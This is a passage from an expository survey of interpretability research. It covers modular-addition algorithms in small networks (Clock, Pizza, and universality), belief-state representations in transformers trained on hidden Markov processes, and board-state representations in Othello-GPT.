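For 10 + 3 mod 12, the two points are (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1), and their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). The midpoint is 0.26 from the centre at an angle of 15°, half the right answer's angle of 30°. Other pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint for 0 + 1 is at 15° and 0.97 from the centre, and the midpoint for 9 + 4 is on the opposite side, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line are the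 slices of the pizza.

To read off the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, and it can do so without multiplying the inputs together. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy for an MLP whose non-linear step replaces negative numbers with zero. Trained networks combine many neurons to get a closer approximation. The resulting score is the Clock's score with an extra factor:

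|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

For 10 + 3 the factor is 0.26, so the right answer scores 0.26 and its neighbours score 0.22. The order is the same as on the Clock, but the right answer's lead is much smaller.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The sums 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers (8, 10 and 0), but all three midpoints are at the centre, which has no direction. The extra factor is cos 90°, or zero, so every candidate answer scores zero. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only about 0.03 for the pairs closest to it. The network reduces this problem by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one may not be nearly opposite on another. Accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six that they identified.

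### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues isolated the main circles of the constant-attention network one at a time and compared its output scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula does fairly well because it shares a factor with the Pizza formula, so the evidence that distinguishes them is in the remaining quarter of the variance, which depends on the distance between a and b.

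Another test, gradient symmetry, measures whether a small change to the vector for a affects the scores in the same way as the same change to the vector for b. The effects should match in the Pizza, where only the sum of the two points matters, whereas in the Clock the effect of moving one point generally depends on where the other is. The symmetry was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the standard transformer. The 99% is weak evidence by itself, since constant attention adds the two vectors and so largely builds the symmetry in, but the 33% does show that the standard transformer did something besides averaging.

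Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention tended towards the Pizza and those with more tended towards the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to reach the Clock. At a width of 1,024, eight times the default, they obtained a Pizza with fully ordinary attention, though only after several tries.

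Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Among those with two, three or four layers, between 6% and 12% did. The others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these networks to future work. The objective and the training data led all of these networks to the same correct answers, but the architecture affected how they computed them.

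### The case for a single algorithm

According to the universality hypothesis, networks that learn similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions, whatever their architecture or random seed. If this is true, researchers who understand one network can expect to understand others. *The Clock and the Pizza* seemed to provide a counterexample in modular addition, one of the simplest tasks available.

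McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both are versions of one algorithm, which resembles a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us replace a sum modulo a large number with sums modulo smaller numbers that have no common factor. For 10 + 3 mod 12, the smaller numbers can be 3 and 4. Modulo 3, the sum becomes 1 + 0 = 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Modulo 4, it becomes 2 + 3, which leaves 1, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore 1, the only number on both lists.

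59 and 113 are prime, so this exact method does not work for them. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. A neuron with a given frequency is active when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Different frequencies produce different groups, and the right answer is the number that the active neurons' groups have in common.

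This account makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with probability at least ρ, for the right answer to lead every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight are enough. In trained networks of several architectures, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus was 66, which has exact factors, networks also preferred frequencies that divide it, as the resemblance to the Chinese remainder theorem would suggest.

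The theory does not fully explain how many frequencies a network learns. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding uses every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding either an embedding or another layer cuts the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared the networks' internal activity directly. They began with the input to a first-layer neuron in the MLP, which is usually close to

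cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If the shifts are equal, this expression depends on a and b only through the sum of their two points, which is just twice the Pizza's midpoint. Taken together, the neurons of one frequency then trace out a filled disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which needs four dimensions instead of two.

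Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc with both constant and ordinary attention, and in each case two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. Their comparison included the original Pizza and Clock models, downloaded from Zhong and colleagues, so a change in the training settings cannot explain the agreement. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the neurons' shifts followed very similar distributions under both kinds of attention. An MLP that received the two vectors side by side, rather than added together, learned the torus.

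They conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally in the form Zhong and colleagues described, where attention passes a point on the circle's edge to the MLP. This does not contradict most of Nanda and colleagues' measurements, because those mainly concern what the network has computed by the end of the MLP.

The two kinds of network still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetry for their own networks and found clearly different distributions for the two kinds, though the values overlapped enough that gradient symmetry could not always be used to tell them apart. In the networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons also had a component of the multiplied form that the Clock requires. The results support a shared core with differences of degree better than they support a single uniform mechanism.

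### What counts as the same algorithm

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on the level at which one describes them. The constant-attention and standard transformers agree at some levels and differ at others:

| Level of description | Comparison of the two kinds of network |
|---|---|
| Answers | Both get every sum right |
| General strategy | Both combine evidence from a few frequencies, according to McCracken and colleagues |
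| Shape of first-layer activity | Both form a disc, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Response to small changes in each number's vector | Nearly symmetric in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, much less so in their Clock network |
| Individual weights | Different in every trained network |

McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to breadth-first search, a standard procedure for exploring a network of connected points that visits nearer points before farther ones. Two programs that carry it out can store their data differently and may have little machine code in common, but most programmers would say they use the same algorithm.

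A more abstract description covers more networks but predicts less about each. "Combine evidence from several frequencies" describes both of Zhong and colleagues' networks, but it doesn't predict which sums they will get wrong if damaged. The Pizza formula does predict this for the Pizza network. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each network to one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular distances between a and b, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Someone could reasonably treat the two as one algorithm if they only want to know how networks add, but not if they need to predict the networks' errors.

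Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make this dependence on level part of a formal definition. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, at a chosen level of abstraction. They show that the definition gives absurd results if no level is specified. To test their method, they wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each procedure and compared their internal activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The sorting procedures were only partly similar, which suggests that "same algorithm" is often a matter of degree.

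The researcher's choice of labels can also create an apparent difference. Earlier studies had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that this difference came from listing the numbers in their ordinary order. For a prime modulus, every number except zero is a power of one suitable base. Modulo 7, the base can be 3, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, and this equals 5 modulo 7, as does 2 × 6. Multiplication is therefore addition with the numbers relabelled, and the two tasks are indistinguishable to a network whose inputs are arbitrary symbols, as Power and colleagues had pointed out.

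Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 with Nanda and colleagues' settings and sorted the numbers by exponent. In that order, only four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 MLP neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order. About 80% of the random seeds Nguyen tried led to this mechanism.

A similar disagreement arose over networks trained to combine reorderings of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, researchers first extended the Clock to such networks, but a later team examined such networks under identical conditions and found a mechanism based on exact groups of reorderings instead. Some disagreements about what networks have learned may therefore come from how researchers analyze them.

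### Equal accuracy with different circuits

The experiments on addition mostly varied the architecture. He and colleagues kept the architecture, objective and task fixed and independently trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, the numbers that carry the network's running state. The task was parity, reporting whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy.

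To find out which units carried the parity, He and colleagues used activation patching. Suppose a network reads 110, which has an even number of ones, and reads 100, which has an odd number, in a separate run. The researchers copy the values of some hidden units from the second run into the first, and the network then reads 010. If those units carry the parity, the network should answer "even", as it would after 100 and 010. Otherwise it should answer "odd". The researchers tested every possible set of units on all 512 combinations of three-digit strings and looked for the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

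The same group examined five language models with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained the same way from different random seeds. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. All were at least 98.9% accurate. At a success threshold of 95%, some models needed two attention heads to carry the answer and others needed three. During the second half of training, the number of heads one model needed rose from two to three and fell back to two, while its accuracy changed little.

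These counts depend on the threshold. At 90%, all five models needed two heads. At the stricter 95% threshold, two networks may get different counts even though they work in almost the same way. If the best pair of heads succeeds 94.9% of the time in one network and 95.1% in the other, the first counts as needing three heads and the second as needing two. A larger set of parity units also doesn't imply a different algorithm, since one network may spread the same information over more units.

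*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution, which is that circuits that look different can do the same job. The researchers used an automated search to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single task, copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different for common and rare tokens, and even repeated searches under the same conditions returned different circuits. But a circuit extracted with one kind of token generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could also detect real differences. In small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules, they found circuits that differed in function as well as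 in structure.

An unreliable search cannot explain the parity result, because He and colleagues checked every set of units. The networks do differ in how many units they need to carry the parity. To show that they also compute it differently, we would need an intervention that affects them differently. Zhong and colleagues' two networks, for example, responded differently when each had only one circle left.

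## Hidden-state processes and what optimal prediction requires a network to represent

In modular addition, researchers had to analyze the internals of a trained network to find out which method it used. When the data come from a process with hidden states, they can use probability theory to work out in advance what information a perfect predictor must represent, then check whether a trained network represents it.

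### The belief state and its update

A hidden Markov process is always in one of several states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, and the probabilities of both depend only on the current state. Suppose there are two states. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8 and state 2 emits A with probability 0.3; otherwise they emit B. After each token, the process switches states with probability 0.1.

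Someone who knows these numbers still cannot tell which state the process is in, but can assign a probability to each. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the hidden states after seeing the data so far. If the observer starts at 50/50 and sees an A, the update has two steps, and a third turns the result into a prediction:

1. Weigh the evidence. State 1 gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and state 2 gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing both by their sum, 0.55, gives 73% and 27%.
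2. Allow for a switch. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.68, which leaves 0.32 for state 2.
3. Predict. The probability that the next token is A is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.64.

The same calculation works for any number of states. Let T be a table for the token just seen, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits that token and moves to state j. If b is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, then

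new belief = bT / (sum of the entries of bT)

The update is recursive because each belief depends on the one before it, so the order of the tokens matters. The probability of another A is 0.50 after A and then B, but 0.55 after B and then A. A running count of As and Bs was enough for prediction in Chedid's example, where the source never changes its rule, but it is not enough here because older tokens are weaker evidence about the current state.

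### What the argument requires

Once the current hidden state is known, earlier tokens add nothing to a prediction. The probability of any continuation is therefore an average over the hidden states, weighted by the probability of each state given the tokens so far. These weights make up the belief state, which is therefore sufficient for predicting the whole future. A predictor of the whole future must also preserve every difference between histories that changes the probability of some continuation, so it needs something like the belief state.

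A complete predictor therefore needs the belief state or something equivalent to it. An equivalent is enough because infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same data, some of them with redundant states. Prediction requires only the distinctions that affect future tokens, whatever states the real process had.

Predicting only the next token can require less. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees 01 knows that the next bit is random and that a 0 will follow it. After 10, the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is 0 with probability 1/4. The next-token prediction is therefore the same after both histories, even though the observer's beliefs about where the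 process is in its cycle differ.

However, the network is trained to predict the next token at every position, so if it lost the difference between 01 and 10, it would do worse one token later. A recurrent network has to keep that difference in its running state, which is its only record of the past, whereas a transformer can recover it by attending to the earlier tokens again. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, conclude that next-token training puts no pressure on a transformer to compress its history into a summary at each position, and they propose an extra objective that does.

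*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) calls a vector a belief state if one can sample the entire rest of the sequence from it with the right probabilities. The paper proves that, for some data, a network can predict every next token perfectly even though its final vector at each position is not a belief state. The same is true of networks that predict each of the next several tokens separately. For example, the separate probabilities of two future bits do not determine whether the bits will always match.

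So the argument specifies what information an optimal predictor needs, but not how a transformer represents or computes it. The information may be in one layer or spread over several, and a linear probe may or may not be able to read it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves one such task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The network may also reach the right belief by steps quite unlike the recursive update.

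### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues ran experiments on the first two of these questions. They trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be represented as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point by its own fixed rule, and applying the three rules in every possible order produces a fractal, a pattern that contains distorted copies of itself at smaller and smaller scales. This pattern would be unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

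For every possible input, Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief and recorded the network's final residual stream. They used linear regression to predict the belief's three probabilities from the residual stream. The predictions formed the fractal when plotted.

They ran several controls to check that the regression had not created the pattern itself. The fractal was absent in snapshots from early in training and sharpened as the loss fell. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on a random 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input was paired with the wrong one, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

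Each belief state in Mess3 has its own next-token probabilities, so experiments on it can't show whether the network keeps more information than it needs for the next token. Shai and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of network, with the same objective, on a process that emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but a predictor needs it to predict the third. This process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

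The network represented them differently. Distances between its representations of the belief states closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but only loosely followed the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network therefore held information it did not need to predict the next token.

No single layer contained all 36 belief states in linear form. The regression found them only when Shai and colleagues joined the activity of all the layers into one vector. This fits the theory, since the last layer needs only the next-token probabilities. But a longer vector also gives the regression more parameters to fit with, and the shuffled and held-out controls they describe were for Mess3. They also did not intervene on either network to check whether it used the belief states.

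### How attention approximates the update

The recursive update is awkward for a transformer, which processes all positions in parallel. Within one layer, an attention head cannot wait for the finished belief at the previous position. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what single-layer transformers trained on Mess3 do instead. Attention treats each earlier token as a separate piece of evidence and adds up the corrections:

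approximate belief = starting belief + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

In the two-state process above, an A that has just appeared adds 0.18 to the probability of state 1. An A one step earlier adds 0.8 times as much, because each chance to switch states multiplies its effect by 0.9 − 0.1. After two As the sum gives 0.83, close to the exact 0.78. After four it gives 1.04, which is impossible for a probability, while the exact belief is 0.84. The sum is too high because it ignores that an A changes the exact belief less when the observer already expects it.

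Piotrowski and colleagues found signs of this approximation in the trained networks. In Mess3, the weight of evidence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. For x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and the attention weights did fall at about that rate, almost regardless of which tokens were present. After attention, the residual stream contained a fractal that differed from that of the true beliefs but had the shape the formula predicted. The MLP then reshaped it into the correct fractal.

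The formula also predicts when one attention head will not be enough. If x is above 1/3, the process tends to leave its current state, and the factor 1 − 3x becomes negative. A token's evidence then counts for a state at one step and against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot reproduce this alternation. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. In networks with two heads, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other supplied the negative ones.

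In these networks, the objective and the data determined which beliefs the final layer should contain, and the architecture shaped how the networks computed them. Piotrowski and colleagues did not work out how the MLP performs the warping, and their formula fits less well when tokens reveal a lot about the hidden state.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a similar network, a transformer with one layer and one head, on another three-state process. They concluded that it had learned a finite-window predictor, which uses only recent tokens. Its attention fell mostly on the last few tokens, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor that uses the last eight. The two accounts are similar despite their different terms, because a sum of separate corrections that fade with distance is itself a kind of window. Such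 a sum differs from a true belief update mainly in ignoring interactions between tokens.

### Several hidden processes at once

Five independent processes with three hidden states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states. A belief about them assigns a probability to each joint state, and because the probabilities sum to one, it has 242 free numbers. An observer who tracks each process separately needs only two numbers per process, or ten in all, and loses no information because the processes are independent.

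*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested which description a transformer learns. Each token, from a vocabulary of 432, combined the outputs of five such processes, with nothing to indicate that it had parts. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activity, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. Each process had its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. Networks with a residual stream wide enough for all 242 numbers in the joint belief gave similar results.

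They then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so the correct beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks' representations still went through a stage with about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, they later expanded and recovered some of the lost information. The loss alone favours the joint belief here, so the early tendency towards separate beliefs is an inductive bias. Recurrent networks partly shared this bias, which suggests that attention is not its only cause.

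*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to processes that influence each other, such as two agents that each respond to what the other just did. As long as the data include both agents' actions, an observer can still track the agents separately without loss, and transformers did this. Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced, and the prediction moved about 98% of the way to what theory required. This intervention worked less well on some other processes.

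Hiding one agent's actions made prediction harder, even though there were fewer kinds of token to predict. In one set of processes, the ideal observer's belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the networks' activity grew from an average of 16 dimensions to 27. What a predictor has to represent therefore depends on both the process and which parts of it appear in the data.

### Tests on pretrained language models

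Researchers tested each of these networks on the same process it was trained on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. Most of the processes were new, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. A model had to infer from the prompt both how the process worked and which state it was in.

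The model's predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. In two of the four families of process, the probes recovered the beliefs more accurately than is possible from the true next-letter probabilities alone, so the models represented more information than they needed to predict the next letter.

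Balcells and colleagues then wrote a different belief into the last ten positions. In the later layers, this moved the predictions to roughly what the new belief implied, while writing in an unrelated belief did not have that effect. They acknowledge that the next-letter probabilities are part of every belief and could alone account for the change.

The models' predictions were less impressive than the probe scores. Predictions from Qwen3.5-9B, the study's main model, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last four letters or so. Readouts fitted to the intermediate layers usually predicted better than the model itself. Chedid's analysis allows for this situation, in which a network holds the information it needs but its final step does not use all of it.

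Dai and colleagues reach a more sceptical conclusion from similar experiments. They compared 12 language models with several standard algorithms on 75 processes, and none of the algorithms matched the models on every process. In Qwen-3-1.7B, they looked for each algorithm's intermediate results and tried replacing them. Replacing a short-window predictor's results changed the output more than replacing those of the other practical methods they tested. They conclude that language models use short-window approximations even where a longer memory would lower the loss. However, replacing the exact belief also steered this model, so the interventions do not clearly favour a window over an approximate belief update.

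The two are hard to tell apart when a process forgets quickly. In the two-state example, the correction from a token shrinks to about a tenth of its original size after ten steps, so a belief computed from the last ten tokens is nearly the full belief. Processes with a much longer memory would make a better test.

Dai and colleagues also found a clear case of a model that encodes information but does not use it. Probes could read the correct belief from OLMo-2-1B, another small language model, with high accuracy. But even when the researchers copied in the entire residual vector from a second prompt, the prediction did not change to match that prompt's belief.

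### From artificial processes to natural text

In principle the argument covers natural text, because for any collection of token sequences there is a hidden Markov process that generates it, if the process may have infinitely many states. But a full belief about the hidden state of the process behind English would be far too large for any residual stream. A network has to leave most of it out, and the theory of optimal prediction does not specify which parts a particular network will keep. Training also stops short of the optimum, so a network can fail to represent distinctions that rarely change a prediction.

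Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, devised a way to test the idea on text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity along one of eight directions. The active direction followed a hidden Markov process arranged in a ring, staying the same for about 20 tokens on average before moving to one of its two neighbours. Because Jerpelea knew the process and the model that wrote the text, he could calculate the ideal observer's belief at every token.

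A 110-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on these documents tracked the hidden variable imperfectly. A probe on the best layer gave an R² of 0.49. Guesses based on the probe picked the right state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for chance.

A comparison model trained on text without the ring, where the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the original model's score therefore reflects an ability to recognise the eight styles of text. The remaining 0.08 probably comes from having learned how the styles follow one another, since the two models scored the same on the part of each document before the first switch, where that knowledge doesn't help.

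Nobody knows the hidden states behind human-written text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's open model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, as a belief about three or four states would. Levinson found 13 candidates. In five of them, position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group, on at least one of two sets of samples. None of the three comparison groups, built from random features, passed this test.

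One of the five seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. It also responded best when Levinson steered the model towards particular corners, but one of the random groups scored nearly as well (0.36 against 0.42). Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

Board games are an intermediate case between artificial processes and natural text. Shai and colleagues point out that in a game like Othello or chess, the position on the board determines the probabilities of all future moves, so it serves as the belief state. There are far too many positions for a network to give each its own dimension, but researchers can work out the true position after every move and look for a representation of it inside the network.

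## Othello and how training on moves produces a representation of the board

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and the players take turns to add a disc of their own colour. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a move can change the colour of discs several squares away, a list of moves does not directly show who owns which square. That makes Othello a useful test of whether a network trained only on lists of moves comes to represent the board.

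### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on such lists. The network, called Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The tokens are arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input shows that two squares are neighbours, that there are two colours, or that there is a board.

Li and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture and objective, each on a different set of games. One set had 20 million games of random legal moves. The other had about 140,000 championship games, a fifth of which they kept for testing. In the random games every legal move is equally likely, so ideal prediction requires working out which moves are legal, but not which are good.

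On new games, the move the network rated most probable was illegal in 93.29% of cases before training, 0.01% after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games. To find out whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every random game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, then trained the network again. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was only 0.02%.

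### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error of at least 20% of the squares, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum, did much better. Their error fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer of the network trained on random games, and to 9.4% at best in the one trained on championship games. On the untrained network, their error stayed above 25%. So although probes this flexible might in principle work out the board from the moves themselves, the trained networks must have done most of that computation.

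The next step was to find out whether the network used this information. Li and colleagues took a game in progress, chose a disc, and adjusted the network's activity until the probe classified the disc as the other colour:

new activity = old activity − step size × derivative of the probe's loss on the altered board

This applies gradient descent to the activity while the weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues repeated the change in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers could otherwise have recovered the old board from unchanged activity. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error.

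After the intervention, the network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 test cases, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network could therefore find the legal moves on boards that no training game could have produced, but only after the researchers intervened.

Changing one disc at a time also showed which discs a prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal. Predictions in the network trained on championship games also depended on many other discs, as expected, since experts consider the whole position. The two networks had the same objective and architecture, so the difference came from the data.

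### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect each disc's colour, whereas Othello-GPT instead records whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were 99.6% accurate on the same network, compared with about 75% for linear probes for the colours.

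The reason is a piece of arithmetic. Let black be +1 and white −1, and let a disc's owner be +1 if it belongs to the player to move and −1 otherwise. Then

colour of the disc = owner × colour of the player to move

For example, a disc that is "mine" (+1) on White's turn (−1) has the colour (+1) × (−1) = −1, which is white. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of two such numbers always equals their product. The probe therefore could not recover the colours, even though the network contained the information needed to work them out. As with Nguyen's relabelled multiplication tables, the researchers' choice of labels had made a simple structure look complicated.

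The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 2.72 without the change. When they removed a disc by adding the direction for "empty", the average was 0.02. The board representation already met all three conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later set for a world model. A weighted sum of the moves cannot give the discs' owners, the model outputs moves rather than a board, and changing the representation changes the output.

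A network can represent the board without using that representation to predict moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that even a one-layer transformer encodes the board linearly, but only deeper ones use this encoding to make their predictions.

Othello-GPT does not always seem to need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the network's representation of the board first became fully correct with the layer where its legal moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Few squares are empty by then and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet changing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions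 as expected, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the change. The network probably combines at least two methods.

### Other networks and other rules

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports the same training with seven language models, from GPT-2 to models with seven billion parameters, such as Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's error rate was below 0.1%. With 20,000 games, it was between 24% and 38%, and for six of the seven models it was higher still when they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Architecture made little difference to the outputs once there was enough data, so the objective and the data together almost completely determined the predictions on familiar games.

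Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal activity. They fitted linear maps from one model's final layer to another's and measured how closely the results matched, with 1 being a perfect match. For random games, the average similarity was between 0.74 and 0.93 when they fitted the maps to matched positions. They regard this as stronger evidence for a learned board than probes provide, but that seems doubtful because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games and still made many illegal moves. Final layers can also resemble each other because the models make similar predictions, whatever the earlier layers represent.

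In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) kept Othello-GPT's architecture and objective but changed the rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another it removes the trapped discs from the board. In all the variants, linear probes could classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When a single network learned two sets of rules, probes fitted to one game could steer the network's predictions in the other almost as well as probes fitted to that second game.

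In a further test, the network learned both ordinary Othello and a scrambled version in which every token stood for a different square. The probes' directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03. One rotation per layer raised this to 0.98, while rotation brought random directions only to 0.68. When Chawla and colleagues rotated the network's activity as it read an ordinary game, the network predicted the right moves for the scrambled version almost perfectly. The representation therefore reflects the structure of the game and does not depend on which token stands for which square.

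### Many local rules

These experiments do not show how the network computes the board state. A person would update the board one move at a time, but Othello-GPT cannot, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Transformers cannot update a belief state token by token for the same reason.

Much of what researchers have found consists of rules about small parts of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is correct when the move traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But it checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied, not who owns them, so it is sometimes wrong and other parts of the network have to correct it.

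Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict the neuron's activity. In one late layer, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may follow longer rules or take part in computations spread over many neurons.

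They then tested whether these neurons did what the trees implied. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs, either of which would make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that responded to one of them. For squares outside the central sixteen, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of those where the other pattern did. The neurons evidently contribute to the prediction in the way their rules describe, but the probability usually didn't fall this far without them, so other mechanisms must contribute as well.

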